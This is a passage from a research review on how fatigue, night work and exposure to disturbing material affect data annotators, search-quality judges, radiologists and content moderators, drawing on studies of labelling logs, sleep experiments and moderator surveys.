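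The formula also makes a U shape more likely. If disagreement fell quickly for half an hour and then levelled off, the best fit could still bend upward later, because a curve with only a linear and a squared term cannot level off. This makes the estimate of nearly doubled odds after four hours especially doubtful.

The curve also depends on what counts as a break. Liao and colleagues tried other limits on the gap allowed within a session, using a simpler model that left out differences between images and annotators. With a ten-minute limit, the odds reached their lowest point, about 45% below the starting level, after 1.3 hours. With a one-hour limit, the lowest point was only 8% below the start and came after 2.3 hours. A longer limit joins the work on either side of a rest into one session, which would flatten the curve if people recover during the rest or have to warm up again after it.

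### The second dataset and what disagreement measures

A second dataset did not show the same pattern. In July 2024, 18 annotators gave 175,962 responses to a single question, whether the object in an image was a pedestrian. The odds ratios in the full model were 0.981 per hour and 1.011 per hour squared, and neither was statistically significant. Judging from the standard errors, the data are inconsistent with effects as large as those in the first dataset, so the smaller size of this dataset does not explain the difference.

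The disagreement rate may also have measured different behaviour in the two datasets. Liao and colleagues counted every "can't solve" as a disagreement. In the first dataset, these made up 1.3% of responses, or about a third of disagreements. In the second, they made up 4.6% of responses, or nearly nine-tenths of disagreements. The rate in the second dataset therefore mostly measures how often people declined to answer. A tired annotator might decline more often to avoid a difficult image, or less often because guessing is just as quick.

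A response that goes against the majority can also be right. If most people glance at a blurry shape and call it a pedestrian, someone who looks longer and sees a statue counts as disagreeing. Liao and colleagues wanted to predict which responses a company could do without. The majority label is a reasonable standard for that, but a weaker one for deciding whether tired people make more mistakes.

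At 0.9 seconds per question, the annotators answered about 67 questions a minute, slightly more than the fastest rate in See and colleagues' predictions for watch-keeping. They would have answered some 6,400 by the low point of the curve, at 1.6 hours. A preference annotator who spends four minutes on each pair would have judged 24 in that time, so there is little reason to expect her work to be at its best at the same point.

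### Crowd workers over weeks and months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can take on small paid tasks. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked whether other people's answers were right. The team had nine million annotations and concentrated on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours.

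Workers' accuracy hardly changed between the start and end of their time on a task. It went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. The workers who checked answers also became about 25% faster. Individual workers were consistent enough that their average accuracy over the first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

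These results are good evidence against a slow decline over weeks of repetitive work, at least among people who choose to continue. They are much weaker evidence against a decline within a single session. If accuracy fell from 98% to 94% in every session and recovered overnight, the average over several months would stay at 96%. Hata and colleagues suggest that workers may avoid fatigue by taking breaks or stopping when they feel tired. If so, accuracy could still decline in people who have to keep going.

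Workers can also put in less effort without their accuracy falling. Over time, they repeated themselves slightly more, and the share of distinct word pairs in their questions and answers fell from 60.7% to 54.0%. About 7% of the workers who described images ended up writing much the same generic phrases for image after image. These phrases were true, so they counted as correct. A preference annotator who stops reading closely could similarly go unnoticed by picking the longer answer, which will often look reasonable.

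Thomas and colleagues cite other studies of crowd workers, by Cai and colleagues (2016) and Zhang and colleagues (2018), in which people became more bored and tired as they went on but the quality of their work did not consistently decline.

### Runs of identical labels

Besides longer average runs, Abdulmumin and colleagues found that streaks of five or more identical labels became more common as the Setswana tweet project went on, another possible sign of inattentive labelling. The increase came mainly from two of the three students, from the fifth batch onward.

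As with average run length, a change in the mix of tweets could explain the increase. Labels drawn at random in the proportions of the finished dataset would produce about eight such streaks in a batch of 500, and about 16 if 60% of the tweets were neutral. The comparison also covers weeks of work, so it does not show that streaks grow within a session.

People also tend to repeat or avoid their previous label for reasons unrelated to fatigue. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear evidence of both tendencies in three datasets. After a bad item, for example, the next one may look better by contrast or worse by association.

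Repetition can even be strongest when labellers are fresh. At Bing, the second label in a session was more likely than the third to match the first, and the third more likely than the fourth. The first label's influence faded some time after the tenth. Thomas and colleagues attribute it to anchoring, the tendency to judge things relative to an earlier value. Researchers who looked only at how often labels repeat could mistake this effect for carelessness at the start of the session.

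The shrinking difference between consecutive scores at Bing is stronger evidence of a change within a session than the Setswana streaks are. The pages came in random order, so a cluster of similar pages is unlikely to explain the decline. Anchoring on the first label should have had the opposite effect, with scores varying more as the anchoring wore off.

### Who is still working late in a session

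Platforms usually give their customers only finished work, which hides the people who gave up. Han, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing*, recorded both finished and abandoned tasks. They asked crowd workers to judge how relevant eight documents were to a topic and to justify each judgment. Workers submitted 7,067 of these tasks and abandoned 11,563, although they left two-thirds of the abandoned tasks before judging any documents.

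Submitted tasks scored 0.74 for agreement with experts and abandoned tasks scored 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose from the first document to the seventh among people who finished, but fell from beginning to end among those who gave up. A customer who saw only the submitted work would conclude that people improve as they go along.

Agreement among the workers who gave up could have fallen without anyone getting tired or doing worse work. Workers had to pass quality checks after the eighth document, and more than half of the tasks abandoned after at least one judgment were abandoned only after a failed check. People who were going to fail therefore made up a growing share of this group as others left. Those who gave up were not simply bad workers either, since some 812 people submitted tasks on some topics and abandoned tasks on others, and they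 did much better on the ones they submitted.

Seeing their own ratings can also make workers quit. Hata and colleagues randomly varied the accuracy workers needed for automatic acceptance and whether they could see their current rating. Neither change significantly affected accuracy. But of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped after falling below it. The remaining workers would look more reliable on average, although the stricter standard had not improved anyone's work.

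Selective stopping can hide a decline that affects everyone. Suppose half of a group of annotators get 90% of their labels right in the first hour, 88% in the second and 86% in the third. The other half get 80% right in the first hour and 76% in the second, then stop. Average accuracy among those still working is 85%, then 82%, then 86%. The average is highest in the third hour because the less accurate half has left, even though every annotator's accuracy fell with each hour worked.

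*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) describes answers on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website. In the combined data, answers written later in a session seem more likely to be accepted as the best, but among sessions of the same length, each answer is less likely to be accepted than the one before. The trends differ because later answers come only from longer sessions, and people who write many answers in a sitting tend to write better ones. *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (2016) found a similar decline in comment quality on that site, and sessions of different lengths already differed at the first comment.

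Comparing sessions of equal length, as *Computational Social Scientist Beware* recommends, removes this problem. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) presents a method that searches data for such reversals, and the method also picks out session length as a variable to split by. Splitting this way can create another problem, because if people tend to stop after something goes badly, the last item in a session will be worse than average even if they are not tired. For labelling logs, it would be safer to look at, say, the first 100 items in every session of at least 150, which leaves out at least the last 50 items before people stopped.

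The annotators who stay longest are not always the best. In Liao and colleagues' second dataset, the odds of disagreement after two hours were about 55% above their starting level in a model that ignored differences between annotators. When the model allowed for each annotator's usual rate of disagreement, the odds were about 1% below the starting level. The people who worked the longest stretches had apparently disagreed more often all along, so selective stopping made it look as if people got worse.

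The Bing analysis also adjusted for each judge's usual generosity, so its results are probably not due to generous judges working longer sessions. It did not rule out differences between a judge's good and bad days. If a judge scores more generously in a good mood and also works longer on those days, her late labels will be higher even if her scoring doesn't change during a session. A platform could avoid this problem by assigning session lengths at random, provided most people worked for the time they were given.

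## Comparisons of day and night work

An annotator six hours into a shift that began at ten at night may be less alert than one six hours into a shift that began at ten in the morning. The night annotator is working while her body clock promotes sleep, and she may have been awake since the previous morning. Annotators in Asia who keep American office hours can work similar night shifts.

### Separating the body clock from time awake

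For most of the day, the body clock counters the pressure to sleep that builds up during waking hours. Dijk found that the clock's push toward wakefulness peaks at about 10 p.m. and is weakest at about 6 a.m., whereas early versions of the standard model put the peak in the afternoon. The clock therefore keeps people awake at the end of a long day and keeps them asleep toward morning, when most of the pressure to sleep has gone. The push toward wakefulness fades during a night worker's shift, and her sleep the next morning tends to break up after a few hours.

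*Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* points out that when people are kept awake for a day or two, time awake and clock time advance together, so their effects cannot be separated. *Sleep-Wake Regulation and Its Impact on Working Memory Performance* describes a method that can separate them, called forced desynchrony. People live for several weeks cut off from the outside world, on a "day" much longer or shorter than 24 hours, with a third of it set aside for sleep. The body clock cannot follow this schedule and runs at its own pace. Over the weeks, researchers can therefore test the same person at almost every combination of body-clock time and hours awake.

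In one such experiment, each "day" lasted almost 43 hours. When their body clock was at 6 a.m., people matched symbols to digits fairly well after five to ten hours awake, but very badly after 20 to 25. At 10 p.m. on the body clock, even 25 hours awake had only a small effect. The effects of time awake and the body clock therefore do not simply add up, since long wakefulness impairs performance most when the clock also promotes sleep. This is one reason to nap before a night shift, and Dijk cites a simulated night shift in which a nap improved performance.

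Time on task also affects performance. In *Time-on-task decrement in vigilance is modulated by inter-individual vulnerability*, 29 people once stayed awake for 40 hours and another time napped for 80 minutes after every 160 minutes awake. They took a ten-minute reaction test every four hours. In both conditions, lapses were more common in the last three minutes of the test than in the first three, but the increase was about four times as large when people had gone without sleep. The increase was especially clear at 4 a.m., after 21 hours awake. Evidently, the performance of someone who badly needs sleep can decline within minutes of starting a task.

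### Simple attention and harder judgments

Attention declines greatly at the worst combination of hours. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance* reports a forced desynchrony experiment in which the control group's average reaction time was 306 milliseconds at the best times and 571 at the worst. In a group that was also chronically short of sleep, the average rose from 297 to 2,614 milliseconds. At the worst times, the standard deviation was larger than the average in both groups, so a few very long lapses probably account for much of the slowing.

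An ordinary night shift has a milder effect. *Increased p‐Tau181 Levels After Overnight Wakefulness Are Associated With Neuroticism* found that young women reacted 36 milliseconds more slowly and had 1.2 more lapses after a simulated night shift than after a night's sleep. In *The nutritional and metabolic impact of night shift work*, shift workers took a sustained attention test at the end of day and night shifts. After night shifts, their accuracy was typically 0.4% lower and they more often responded when they should have held back, but their reaction times did not change.

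Complex thinking seems to hold up better without sleep than simple attention does. Dijk reports that simple alertness suffers much more than working memory, and *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* also found the largest effect on simple attention. However, the tests differ in other ways, including their length, and a long, dull test may make people look more impaired than a short, interesting one. If the pattern applies to preference annotation, an annotator at 4 a.m. might still follow a difficult argument but overlook a false sentence in it.

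Some errors are as common in the morning as at night. In *Differential Impact of Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Timing*, Collet, Ftouni and colleagues (2020) kept 22 people awake for 40 hours and repeatedly asked them to look away from something that had just appeared. Their failure rate was highest in the morning, fell until the evening, and then rose overnight to the first morning's level.

### Radiologists on night shifts

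In *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018) tested 12 radiologists on 20 bone X-rays, 15 of which showed a fracture. Each radiologist took the test once at 4 p.m., near the end of a nine-hour day shift, and once at 8 a.m., after a nine-hour night shift. Because they had worked for about the same time on both occasions, the comparison mostly shows the effect of night work and lost sleep.

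Accuracy, measured as in the earlier tests of radiologists, was 0.926 after the day's work and 0.806 after the night's. Eleven of the 12 readers did worse after the night shift. The drop was more than three times the loss that Krupinski's team found after a day's reading. The hit rate fell from 69% to 60% and the false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 12%, which would mean that d′ fell from 2.0 to 1.4. The readers were less able to recognise a fracture, and showed no sign of the growing caution seen in watch-keeping experiments. But the false-alarm rates are based on only four and seven mistakes, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

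The radiologists also spent 45% longer on each case after a night shift, although readers usually speed up over a day. Hanna and colleagues suggest that people are impatient at the end of a day but sleepy at the end of a night. The radiologists may also have slowed down because they knew an eye-tracker was recording them. A radiologist with a queue of urgent scans could not take so much extra time and might miss more. However, the radiologists reported much less motivation after the night shift, and this drop might matter less with a real patient.

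In hospital records, the difference between day and night is smaller. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) covers 10,090 scans of the abdomen and pelvis, read outside normal hours by 32 radiologists in advanced training. Senior doctors found clinically important errors in 2.0% of daytime readings and 3.0% of night readings. The rate was 2.5% in the first half of the night and 3.7% in the second. The gap between 2.0% and 2.5% could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that accuracy fell at night comes mainly from the second half, when the radiologists had worked longest and their body clocks made them least alert. They worked less intensely at night, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift*, so they probably didn't make more errors because they were rushed. But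 patients who need a scan at 4 a.m. may have more complicated problems, which could also explain some of the difference.

The difference between daytime and overnight accuracy seems to depend on the difficulty of the scan. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, examined 5.9 million scans read remotely by radiologists at an American teleradiology company. For common scans, the client hospital's final report disagreed in a major way with 0.13% of daytime readings and 0.14% of overnight ones, a difference of one scan in 10,000. For advanced scans such as MRI, the rates were 0.15% and 0.23%, a difference of one in 1,250. This may be consistent with the laboratory finding that simple attention suffers most, because an MRI examination contains many images and gives a sleepy reader more chances to overlook something.

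The results for common scans are less clear than those for advanced ones. Zhou and colleagues also report that the risk of a major disagreement for common scans was 43% lower by day, which is hard to reconcile with rates of 0.13% and 0.14%. The comparison tests night work only if the hours are in the reader's local time, since a radiologist on another continent may read an "overnight" scan in the afternoon.

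Some hospitals found no clear increase in errors at night. Huhtanen and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection*, found no significant rise in errors on evening or night shifts, although residents made somewhat more at night. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes an emergency department that also found no increase, and that gives its radiologists 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 hours off afterwards. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports an analysis of children's scans in which colleagues flagged the most readings for review among radiologists working between 5 and 10 p.m. The body clock strongly promotes wakefulness at that time, so workload or the mix of cases may be a better explanation than sleepiness.

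### The first night and the nights after it

*Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness* (Vieten, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 studies in which workers rated their sleepiness on a nine-point scale. Average sleepiness was 5.2 on night shifts and 4.2 on day shifts, and people were least sleepy on afternoon shifts. Sleepiness rose steadily over the first seven hours of a night shift but showed no consistent trend over a day shift. Hours worked alone cannot explain this difference, though the body clock may hide some of their effect during the day.

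Workers were sleepiest on the first night of a run of night shifts, and their performance may also be worst then. Holme, Moen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation across consecutive night shifts at 71°N*, gave a three-minute reaction test to 112 workers at an industrial plant in Arctic Norway, who worked seven mornings or seven nights in a row. Near the end of the first night, their average speed corresponded to a reaction time of about 235 milliseconds. By the sixth night it was 228, the same as their average on morning shifts. In the dark season, lapses were 87% more common on the first night than on the first morning, but no more common on the sixth night than on the sixth morning. Near-constant daylight in the other season made no detectable difference. A longer test might have shown a larger drop in performance.

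Injuries show a different pattern. *How to schedule night shift work* describes a pooled analysis of eight studies, mostly from industry, in which the risk of injury rose with each consecutive night and was highest on the fourth. *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* reports that hospital staff were no more likely than usual to be hurt during a night shift, but had 33% higher odds of injury on the shift after a night shift. Vieten and colleagues suggest that people may make up for sleepiness with extra effort, and that ratings of sleepiness miss other forms of fatigue. Injuries also depend on machinery, lifting and other hazards that annotators do not face, so reaction times are probably a better guide to annotation work.

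A fixed night schedule may be safer than a rotating one. *Permanent night work and risk of injuries* used payroll data to compare nurses and assistant nurses on different schedules. For every 1,000 nurses, there were 106 injuries a year on permanent nights, 95 on permanent days, and 140 among those who rotated between days, evenings and nights. The figures for assistant nurses, in the same order, were 105, 121 and 153. However, people who cope badly with night work may leave it, and the tasks at night differ from those during the day.

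### Bing judges by hour, weekday and festival

Thomas and colleagues found that the judges who score web pages for Bing gave their lowest scores between 2 and 6 a.m. local time and their highest in the morning and early afternoon. The hourly averages ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it on a 100-point scale. That 6.5-point range is equivalent to rating about one page in four a step lower, and is six times the drift the researchers found over an hour of a session.

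More than 100 judges were active at every hour of the day. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for each judge's usual generosity, so harsher judges working at night do not fully explain it.

It is less certain that tiredness made the judges harsher. During the day, the scores they gave rose the longer they worked, which the researchers attributed to fatigue, but overnight they fell the longer the judges worked. If fatigue raises scores during the day, the overnight fall needs another explanation. Thomas and colleagues suggest mood, and cite research in which people who were awake overnight smiled much less.

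The day and night pages could also have differed, because the platform randomised only among the pages available at the time. The labels do not record whether a judge working at 3 a.m. had been up all night or had just slept. There were also no known right answers to check the scores against, so the night scores might even have been more accurate.

Scores varied less between weekdays, from 1.02 points below average to 1.22 above, and were generally higher early in the week. American judges gave much higher scores at weekends, while Spanish judges gave very low ones on Mondays. Fatigue building up over a working week would not easily explain such different national patterns, so local routines or moods are more likely causes.

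In April 2021, one of Bing's daily quality measures, which normally varied by about 0.1 points, fell by almost 1.5 points virtually overnight. The drop came mainly from judges in a few countries, most of which had large populations observing a major religious festival that had just begun. When Microsoft collected new labels later, the scores returned to normal, which suggests that the change was in the judges rather than the search results. Hunger, lost sleep or a disrupted routine could be responsible, but the researchers had no way to interview the judges to find out.

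To prevent such errors, Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing the pages from competing search engines for labelling at the same time. For preference annotators, the risk is greatest when they score answers one at a time instead of side by side, especially if one model's answers arrive by day and another's by night.

### Offshore teams and the client's clock

Whether an offshore annotator works at night depends on where she and her client are and on whether she has to keep the client's hours. The table shows the local times she would have to work to match a client's nine-to-five day in summer. In winter, they are all an hour later. The table doesn't show how many annotators work these hours.

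| Client's office | Manila | Bengaluru | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 4 p.m. to midnight | 1:30 to 9:30 p.m. | 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. |
| New York | 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. | 6:30 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. | 4 p.m. to midnight |
| San Francisco | Midnight to 8 a.m. | 9:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. | 7 p.m. to 3 a.m. |

A Kenyan team on New York hours would work in the late afternoon and evening, when the body clock most strongly promotes wakefulness. A Philippine team on San Francisco hours would work through the whole period when the Bing judges gave their lowest scores. If its members went back to sleeping at night on weekends, they might also go through the difficult first night every week.

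Most preference annotation does not need to happen at a particular hour, so it can be done during the day. A client may want annotators available for meetings or questions, but that doesn't require a full night shift. A Manila team that started at 7 a.m. would still share an hour with the San Francisco office, where it would be 4 p.m. the previous day.

Live moderation cannot wait until morning, because people may see a harmful post before a moderator removes it. Someone has to be working at every hour, but it need not be night where they are. Teleradiology companies can use time differences to avoid night work. At midnight in July, a hospital in New York can send a scan to a radiologist in Sydney, where it is 2 p.m. An annotation team that keeps a distant client's hours, by contrast, works at night on items that could have waited until the next day.

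Hospitals often treat overnight readings as provisional and have another doctor check them. A labelling platform could similarly ask a day team to relabel a random sample of items from each shift, without telling them which shift the items came from. If the sample included items with known answers, the platform could also tell whether night labels were less accurate or only harsher.

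## Surveys and experiments on work with disturbing content

Content moderators, some of whom work at night, check posts, images and videos that users or software have flagged, and decide whether they break a platform's rules. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift. Some of this content is only spam, but some shows violence or the sexual abuse of children.

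AI developers need people to do similar work. Safety raters label text and images as violent, sexual or likely to encourage self-harm, so that developers can train filters to catch such material or models to refuse requests for it. Red-teamers try to provoke AI systems into giving harmful answers. Some moderators already work for AI companies. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta* reports that more than 150 people moderating for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in May 2023.

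In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, or about 65 hours a month at five days a week. In the two weeks before the survey, they had an average of 13 unwanted memories of things they had seen at work, though the number varied widely. The researchers expect similar risks in red-teaming, although they surveyed only moderators.

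### How common distress is

The surveys in the table used different measures and recruited participants in different ways. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) include unwanted memories and avoidance of reminders.

| Moderators | Recruitment | Measure | Over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 at international contractors | Emails, with $50 for taking part | PTSD questionnaire | 25.9% |
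| The same 166 | | Depression questionnaire | 48.5% |
| 19 in the Seattle area | Emails, social media and flyers, with $200 for taking part | PTSD questionnaire | 26.3% |
| The same 19 | | Clinical interview for PTSD | 5.3% |
| 160 at one company | Survey sent to its staff of about 200 | Distress questionnaire | 24.4% |
| An earlier, separate sample | Anonymous online survey | The same distress questionnaire | 34.6% |

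People can score above the PTSD threshold on a questionnaire without having a diagnosis of PTSD. Five of the 19 Seattle moderators scored above the threshold, but trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one of the five. Gauthier and colleagues also give a PTSD figure of 47.8% for the international sample. This figure and the 25.9% are based on the same 43 people, but the 47.8% is their share of the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma.

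Gauthier and colleagues compared the Seattle moderators with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see distressing material. They report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this figure is based on three cases among the moderators and none among the other workers. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, and the groups did not differ three months later. Moderators also had much higher PTSD scores in the interviews (d = 1.50), but interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. They counted every moderator as having one because of their work, but only one of the comparison workers, so the other 25 seem to have scored zero automatically.

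Spence and DeMarco have the most representative sample, because about 80% of the company's moderators replied. Anonymous online surveys may attract people the job has harmed, which could explain why the earlier survey found a higher rate of distress. Even at this company, 34% of moderators scored in a range associated with clinical depression.

Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 to 4.7 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. But the survey asked how often they saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more of the same material distressing, so causation could run in either direction.

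Neither survey measured people's mental health before they took the job. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) came closer by following 311 new moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, from their first three months on the job. On a scale from 10 to 50, traumatic stress averaged 21.1 at the start, 21.5 after five to ten months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose by about one point.

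Average traumatic stress held steady partly because of who answered. Only 131 people completed the last survey. They had started at an average of 20.2, while the other 180 had started at about 21.8, judging from the published averages. Among the 131, traumatic stress rose by one point, which was not statistically significant. Savio and colleagues do not know how many of the others had left, declined to answer or joined too late for a third survey.

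TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits that might put them at risk, and it offered all participants resilience training. Savio and colleagues, who work for the company, suggest that the training protected people, but their study had no comparison group. The results may not apply to moderators whose employers neither screen nor support them.

### The Kenyan diagnoses

In Kenya, former Facebook moderators sued Facebook's owner, Meta, and Samasource, the contractor that employed them. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reports that psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD and other conditions. Kanyanya heads mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. Lawyers filed his reports in court on 4 December 2024.

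*Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content* puts the share of former moderators with severe PTSD symptoms at 81%. The symptoms seem to have lasted. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* quotes an affidavit in which Kanyanya said many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

These diagnoses are stronger evidence of illness than questionnaire scores, because a psychiatrist examined each person. They do not show how common PTSD is among moderators, since people who are ill have more reason to sue. The moderators also worked in harsh conditions for low pay, which may have contributed to their illness. Still, more than 140 diagnoses among one contractor's former staff are evidence of considerable harm.

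### Whether exposure changes judgments

A moderator can be ill and still make the right decisions. Someone who sleeps badly after months of violent videos will still recognise a beheading and know that the rules forbid it. Distress seems more likely to affect decisions on borderline cases. A moderator who has grown used to violence might need to see more of it before removing a post, while an anxious one might remove anything doubtful. One who avoids looking closely might miss violations.

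The evidence for desensitisation comes largely from moderators' self-reports. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which moderators described feeling cynical, detached and desensitised. Moderators who feel less may still rate material as just as severe, because they can apply a written rule without being upset.

*Awe versus Aww* reports that when over 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts, those who had done the work longest had the strongest negative experience. This complicates the idea that moderators grow numb, because if they mostly did, the longest-serving moderators should have reacted least. But the study compared different people, and those who started earlier may have worked under worse conditions.

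Research on moral judgment more directly supports the idea that repeated exposure changes severity ratings. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) found that descriptions of wrongdoing seemed truer but less unethical when people encountered them repeatedly. Their participants gave moral opinions, however, so the finding may not extend to moderators, who have to apply a platform's policy.

If a moderator's severity ratings fall over a year, the cause could be desensitisation or improved accuracy. Newcomers may overrate a shocking image that the rules class as mild, then learn to rate it correctly with practice. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the moderator's ratings with agreed correct ratings for the same images.

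### Coming to believe repeated claims

The best evidence of changed judgment in professional moderators is about what they believe. People tend to rate a claim as more accurate when they have seen it before, a tendency psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) cite press reports of moderators who came to doubt parts of the Holocaust after reviewing conspiracy theories. They ran two experiments with TaskUs moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, to test whether repetition could cause such a change.

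In the first experiment, 199 moderators read 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false, and rated how interesting each one was. After filling out some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

Repetition had a similar effect on true and false headlines, so moderators could still tell them apart about as well as before. However, they used a lower criterion for calling a headline true.

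The second experiment tested a way to prevent this. Of 239 moderators, 134 again began by rating how interesting the headlines were, and the other 105 began by rating how accurate they were. Everyone later rated the accuracy of repeated and new headlines. Those who had first rated interest judged repeated false headlines 0.09 points more accurate than new ones on a six-point scale. Rating accuracy first reduced this difference by 0.15 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.28), which removed the effect. Lin and colleagues found much the same in surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines.

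Part of the benefit may come from consistency. People who had already rated a headline as false could repeat that answer from memory, whereas those who had rated how interesting it was had no earlier judgment of its truth to repeat. Repeating the first answer would still be useful if it was right, but it could also preserve a mistake.

Lin and colleagues recommend occasionally asking moderators to judge accuracy, but their experiment tested a more demanding task, in which people judged the accuracy of every headline when they first saw it. General reminders may be less effective. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no significant benefit from warning people that some claims might be false, although marking particular claims as true or false did make a difference.

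These experiments also involved a single repetition within one sitting. Lin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the effect grows with more exposures, so months of moderation could have a larger effect. But checking claims for accuracy protected people in the experiment, so moderators who do this may be at less risk than those who read the same false claims while checking only for violence or hate speech.

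### Blurred and greyscale images

Facebook lets moderators blur images or remove their colour to make them less upsetting, but a strong blur may also hide what the moderator needs to see. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each classified nine images as sexual, violent or safe. Judging from the published percentages, 30 to 38 people used each design. The last column gives the share who agreed that such work would leave them emotionally drained.

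| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | | 40% |
| Medium blur | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Strong blur | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Strong blur with a slider to adjust it | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal an area | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal an area | +0.4 points | 18% |

A blur that workers could not remove made them less accurate. When they could adjust the blur or reveal part of the image, their accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy without a blur. Time per task did not differ significantly between any of the designs.

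The effects on mood were less consistent. Workers with the slider reported more positive mood than those with no blur, and workers who could hover reported less exhaustion, but neither design clearly reduced negative mood. Das and colleagues tested many outcomes on small groups, so one or two differences could easily arise by chance. The workers had also judged only nine images and were imagining how they would feel after a full day of this work.

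Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, ran a more realistic test with moderators at Google. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. The 76 who switched to greyscale reported more positive mood. The 37 who switched to blurred images reported less, and found the blur frustrating. Negative mood did not change in either group. Everyone saw the unaltered images first, so the improvement with greyscale may have come from moderators expecting it to help, or from something else that changed between the two periods.

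In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 Mechanical Turk workers to ordinary, blurred or greyscale versions of the same 32 images. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. The workers then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. Neither blurring nor greyscale reduced these unwanted memories.

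In a second study, 365 workers chose which version to see, and 70% chose ordinary images, often because they wanted to judge accurately. The 110 who chose altered images fared no better than those who chose ordinary ones, and rated their unwanted memories as more distressing, perhaps because people who were more sensitive chose them. Yet 68% of those who chose greyscale said it had made the images less upsetting. A company that only asked moderators whether altering the images helped could wrongly conclude that it worked.

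Accuracy hardly differed between versions. In the randomised study, people flagged an average of 13.4 to 13.6 of 14 clear violations. But Lewitzka and colleagues chose a mild blur that left the images recognisable, and excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14. If the blur caused some people to miss more than three, this rule would have removed them from the results.

There is little reason to use a fixed blur, since one strong enough to hide the worst details seems to reduce accuracy, and the milder version did not help people feel better. Blur that moderators can lift on each image is more promising because it preserves accuracy, but its emotional benefits need a larger test. Other changes may help with video. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that showing footage in a cartoon style, or mixing in positive videos, significantly reduced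 negative emotions.

These findings do not establish that images can be altered without distorting severity ratings, because Das and Lewitzka had people decide only what an image showed or whether it broke a rule. A safety rater grading injuries from mild to extreme may rely on colour and fine detail, so greyscale could lower her ratings even if she still recognises every injury.

### Measuring change over months

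As in long labelling sessions, the people who stay in this work may be those who cope best, since others may refuse it, fail the screening or leave early. Low turnover does not solve this problem, because a company that rarely hires has few newcomers to compare with its veterans.

The rules moderators apply and the material they review also change. If a platform starts allowing news footage of war injuries, its moderators will remove fewer violent images, and a researcher could mistake this for desensitisation. If the platform's software gets better at removing obvious violations, moderators will see a larger share of borderline cases and may seem less accurate.

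Limits on exposure make it harder to measure the effect of hours worked. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and daily hours of distressing material, but most of their moderators spent four hours or less a day on it, possibly because employers had set a cap. The finding therefore doesn't rule out harm from longer exposure.

A convincing study would test moderators before they first saw disturbing material and then every few months, including after they left the job. Each test would use new but equally difficult items and the same version of the rules. Experts would agree on the correct answers beforehand, so researchers could measure missed violations and false alarms. Moderators would also rate each item's severity separately, which would show whether their feelings about the material had changed without affecting their decisions.

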